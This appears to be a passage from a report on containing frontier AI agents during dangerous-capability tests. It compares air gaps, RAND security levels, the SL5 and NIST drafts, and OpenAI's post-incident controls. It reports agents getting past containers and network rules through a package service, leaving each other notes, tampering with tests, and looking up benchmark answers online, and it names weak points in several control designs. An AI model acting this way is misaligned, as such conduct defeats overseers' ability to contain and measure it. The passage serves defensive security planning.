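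Physical isolation starts at level 4, where the weights sit on separate machines. The few connections to those machines go through special hardware that can't run arbitrary programs and accepts only simple requests to the model. This protects the weights well, but it doesn't contain an agent, because a laboratory could follow every level 4 rule for storing weights while the agent's commands ran on a machine with internet access.

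RAND allows two arrangements at level 5. One is a completely isolated network, which RAND expects laboratories to use for training and some or all of their research. The other is a sealed device that can run or fine-tune a model but can't output its weights, intended for products that customers use. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. The isolated network is a better fit for a test with safeguards switched off, because the sealed device protects only the weights.

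RAND also requires independent layers of protection: two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. A layer counts as independent only if it should hold even when all the others fail. By that standard, OpenAI's containers and network rules were not independent, because agents got around both through one package service.

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought level 3 was enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts disagreed most about measures that would slow research. RAND doesn't estimate the total cost, but it expects a security team of about 100 people at level 4 and above.

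### The SL5 draft and NIST's draft

Thiergart and colleagues turn RAND's highest security level into a design for a whole company. They want AI laboratories to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Their first draft, from March 2026, focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and security features in chips.

The company trains its models and runs them internally on one air-gapped network. Every machine and desk with access to that network is in a shielded Red Zone. A Black Zone has no network path to protected information, though it may be in the same building. The Weight Enclaves within the network run only software that the company has tested and signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively there. When a model designs an experiment, the code runs elsewhere on the network, in a confined physical or virtual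 machine.

The draft calls the enclaves air-gapped too, but it lets new code and requests to the model pass through their boundaries. They would not meet Shirey's definition, under which only people carry data across. The wider network can also span several cities, connected by lines encrypted with devices from two different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether such lines can withstand a state attacker.

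This architecture protects a company better from outsiders than from its own agents. An agent that broke out of its confined machine would still be behind the air gap, but it would share a network with much of the company's research. A dangerous-capability test would be safer on a smaller network with its own air gap.

For now, the draft relies on its defences against states to protect against models that "exfiltrate themselves" or sabotage research. That is reasonable for network paths and shielding. It fits less well with what happened at OpenAI, where agents left each other notes and tampered with tests, things a spy would seldom need to do.

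NIST's draft guidance, SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026), divides an AI data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management. It mentions that some high-security sites limit the rate at which data enters and leaves. It recommends physical air gaps only "sometimes", to keep training data clean and legally compliant. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers may break out of containers and virtual machines, and they count autonomous agents as insiders. The guidance doesn't cover buildings, staff or supply chains, which NIST intends to address separately.

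The NIST draft is therefore more useful for designing a gateway than a sealed room. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the draft calls the gateway to AI services "a critical security chokepoint" and recommends that people approve critical operations, such as putting a model into production. The guidance is voluntary, but Wiley notes that earlier NIST publications became requirements in government contracts. Until a standard for AI data centres exists, the Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and adding what AI hardware needs. The SL5 draft also builds on NIST's controls.

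### Tests on classified networks

The US government may already be running tests of this kind. In May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluations before release and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the models will be tested in classified environments. The Decoder reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards.

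These agreements show that companies will let a government test their models in places with strict physical security. They are not evidence that such places can contain an agent, since CAISI does not appear to have published how it moves weights and results across the boundary or whether any agent has tried to leave. A classified network can also connect many computers, as the spread of agent.btz showed, so an agent under test would need to be isolated from both the internet and the rest of the network.

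### Whether to cut tests off completely

After the Hugging Face intrusion, security experts told the trade publication CRN that the models with the strongest hacking skills may need a fully closed environment (Alspach, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). Their case rests on the fact that OpenAI's agents found flaws that nobody knew about. An agent can attack any service it is allowed to use, and an air gap removes all of those targets without anyone having to find the flaws first.

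The design company ZURB collected similar views. Heather Ceylan, head of security at the cloud company Box, called for removing every network route out and keeping track of all exits. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI called for air-gapped networks, but expected that companies wouldn't pay for them "until they're forced to". No company has published what an air-gapped test costs. If MIRI's estimates are right, shielding would be a small part of the cost. The larger costs are probably duplicate servers, on-site staff and slower research, which Anthropic has started to measure with its prototypes.

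OpenAI has chosen to strengthen its connected research environment. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. Technical controls block this code from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service, but tasks that need web content can use a cached copy. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can reach, and developing tools that use its own models to regularly attack its defences.

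OpenAI's monitoring rules are now stricter, to address the decision in June to let the run continue. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on stopping tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that the trouble began with a spreadsheet task in ordinary training. An air gap around the hacking tests alone would not have covered that task, and isolating all training would be far more work. OpenAI also argues that no single control is fully reliable, and a laboratory that trusts an air gap enough to neglect other controls is relying on a single one. However, OpenAI's plan still gives some high-risk agents a service that fetches or stores material from the internet.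 Artifactory was that kind of service, so the plan depends on building the new one better and catching what gets through.

A third concern is that a closed test may underestimate what an agent can do. One of the biggest challenges for developers is understanding how a model's capabilities behave "under realistic conditions", according to Teiss' *OpenAI’s Hugging Face incident raises fresh questions about AI security testing*. Human attackers download tools, look things up and adapt to systems that change, which is why AISI gave its agents internet access. An agent without these resources may do worse than it would in a criminal's hands. Underestimating a dangerous capability is more harmful than overestimating it, because a company might release the model with too few safeguards.

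But internet access can distort results in the other direction. OpenAI's agents used it to search for the answers to ExploitGym, which made the test a worse measure of their skill at finding and exploiting flaws. An air gap with a good stock of tools probably improves the measurement when the agent's task is to break into a program supplied with the test.

An air gap reduces realism more when the test involves live websites, cloud services or how an agent treats strangers. Testers can build imitations of these inside the isolated network, but Anthropic's models sometimes treated even real companies as part of a simulation. An attack on an imitation company is therefore weak evidence of what the model would do to a company it knew to be real.

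A laboratory can answer the two questions with separate tests. It can turn the safeguards off behind an air gap to measure the most a model can do, and leave them on in a connected environment to study how the model behaves with real tools. Attacks on infrastructure fell a hundredfold under OpenAI's ordinary product settings, which suggests that the safeguards would make the connected test much less dangerous. AISI's experience is still a reason to limit which outside systems the agent can reach.
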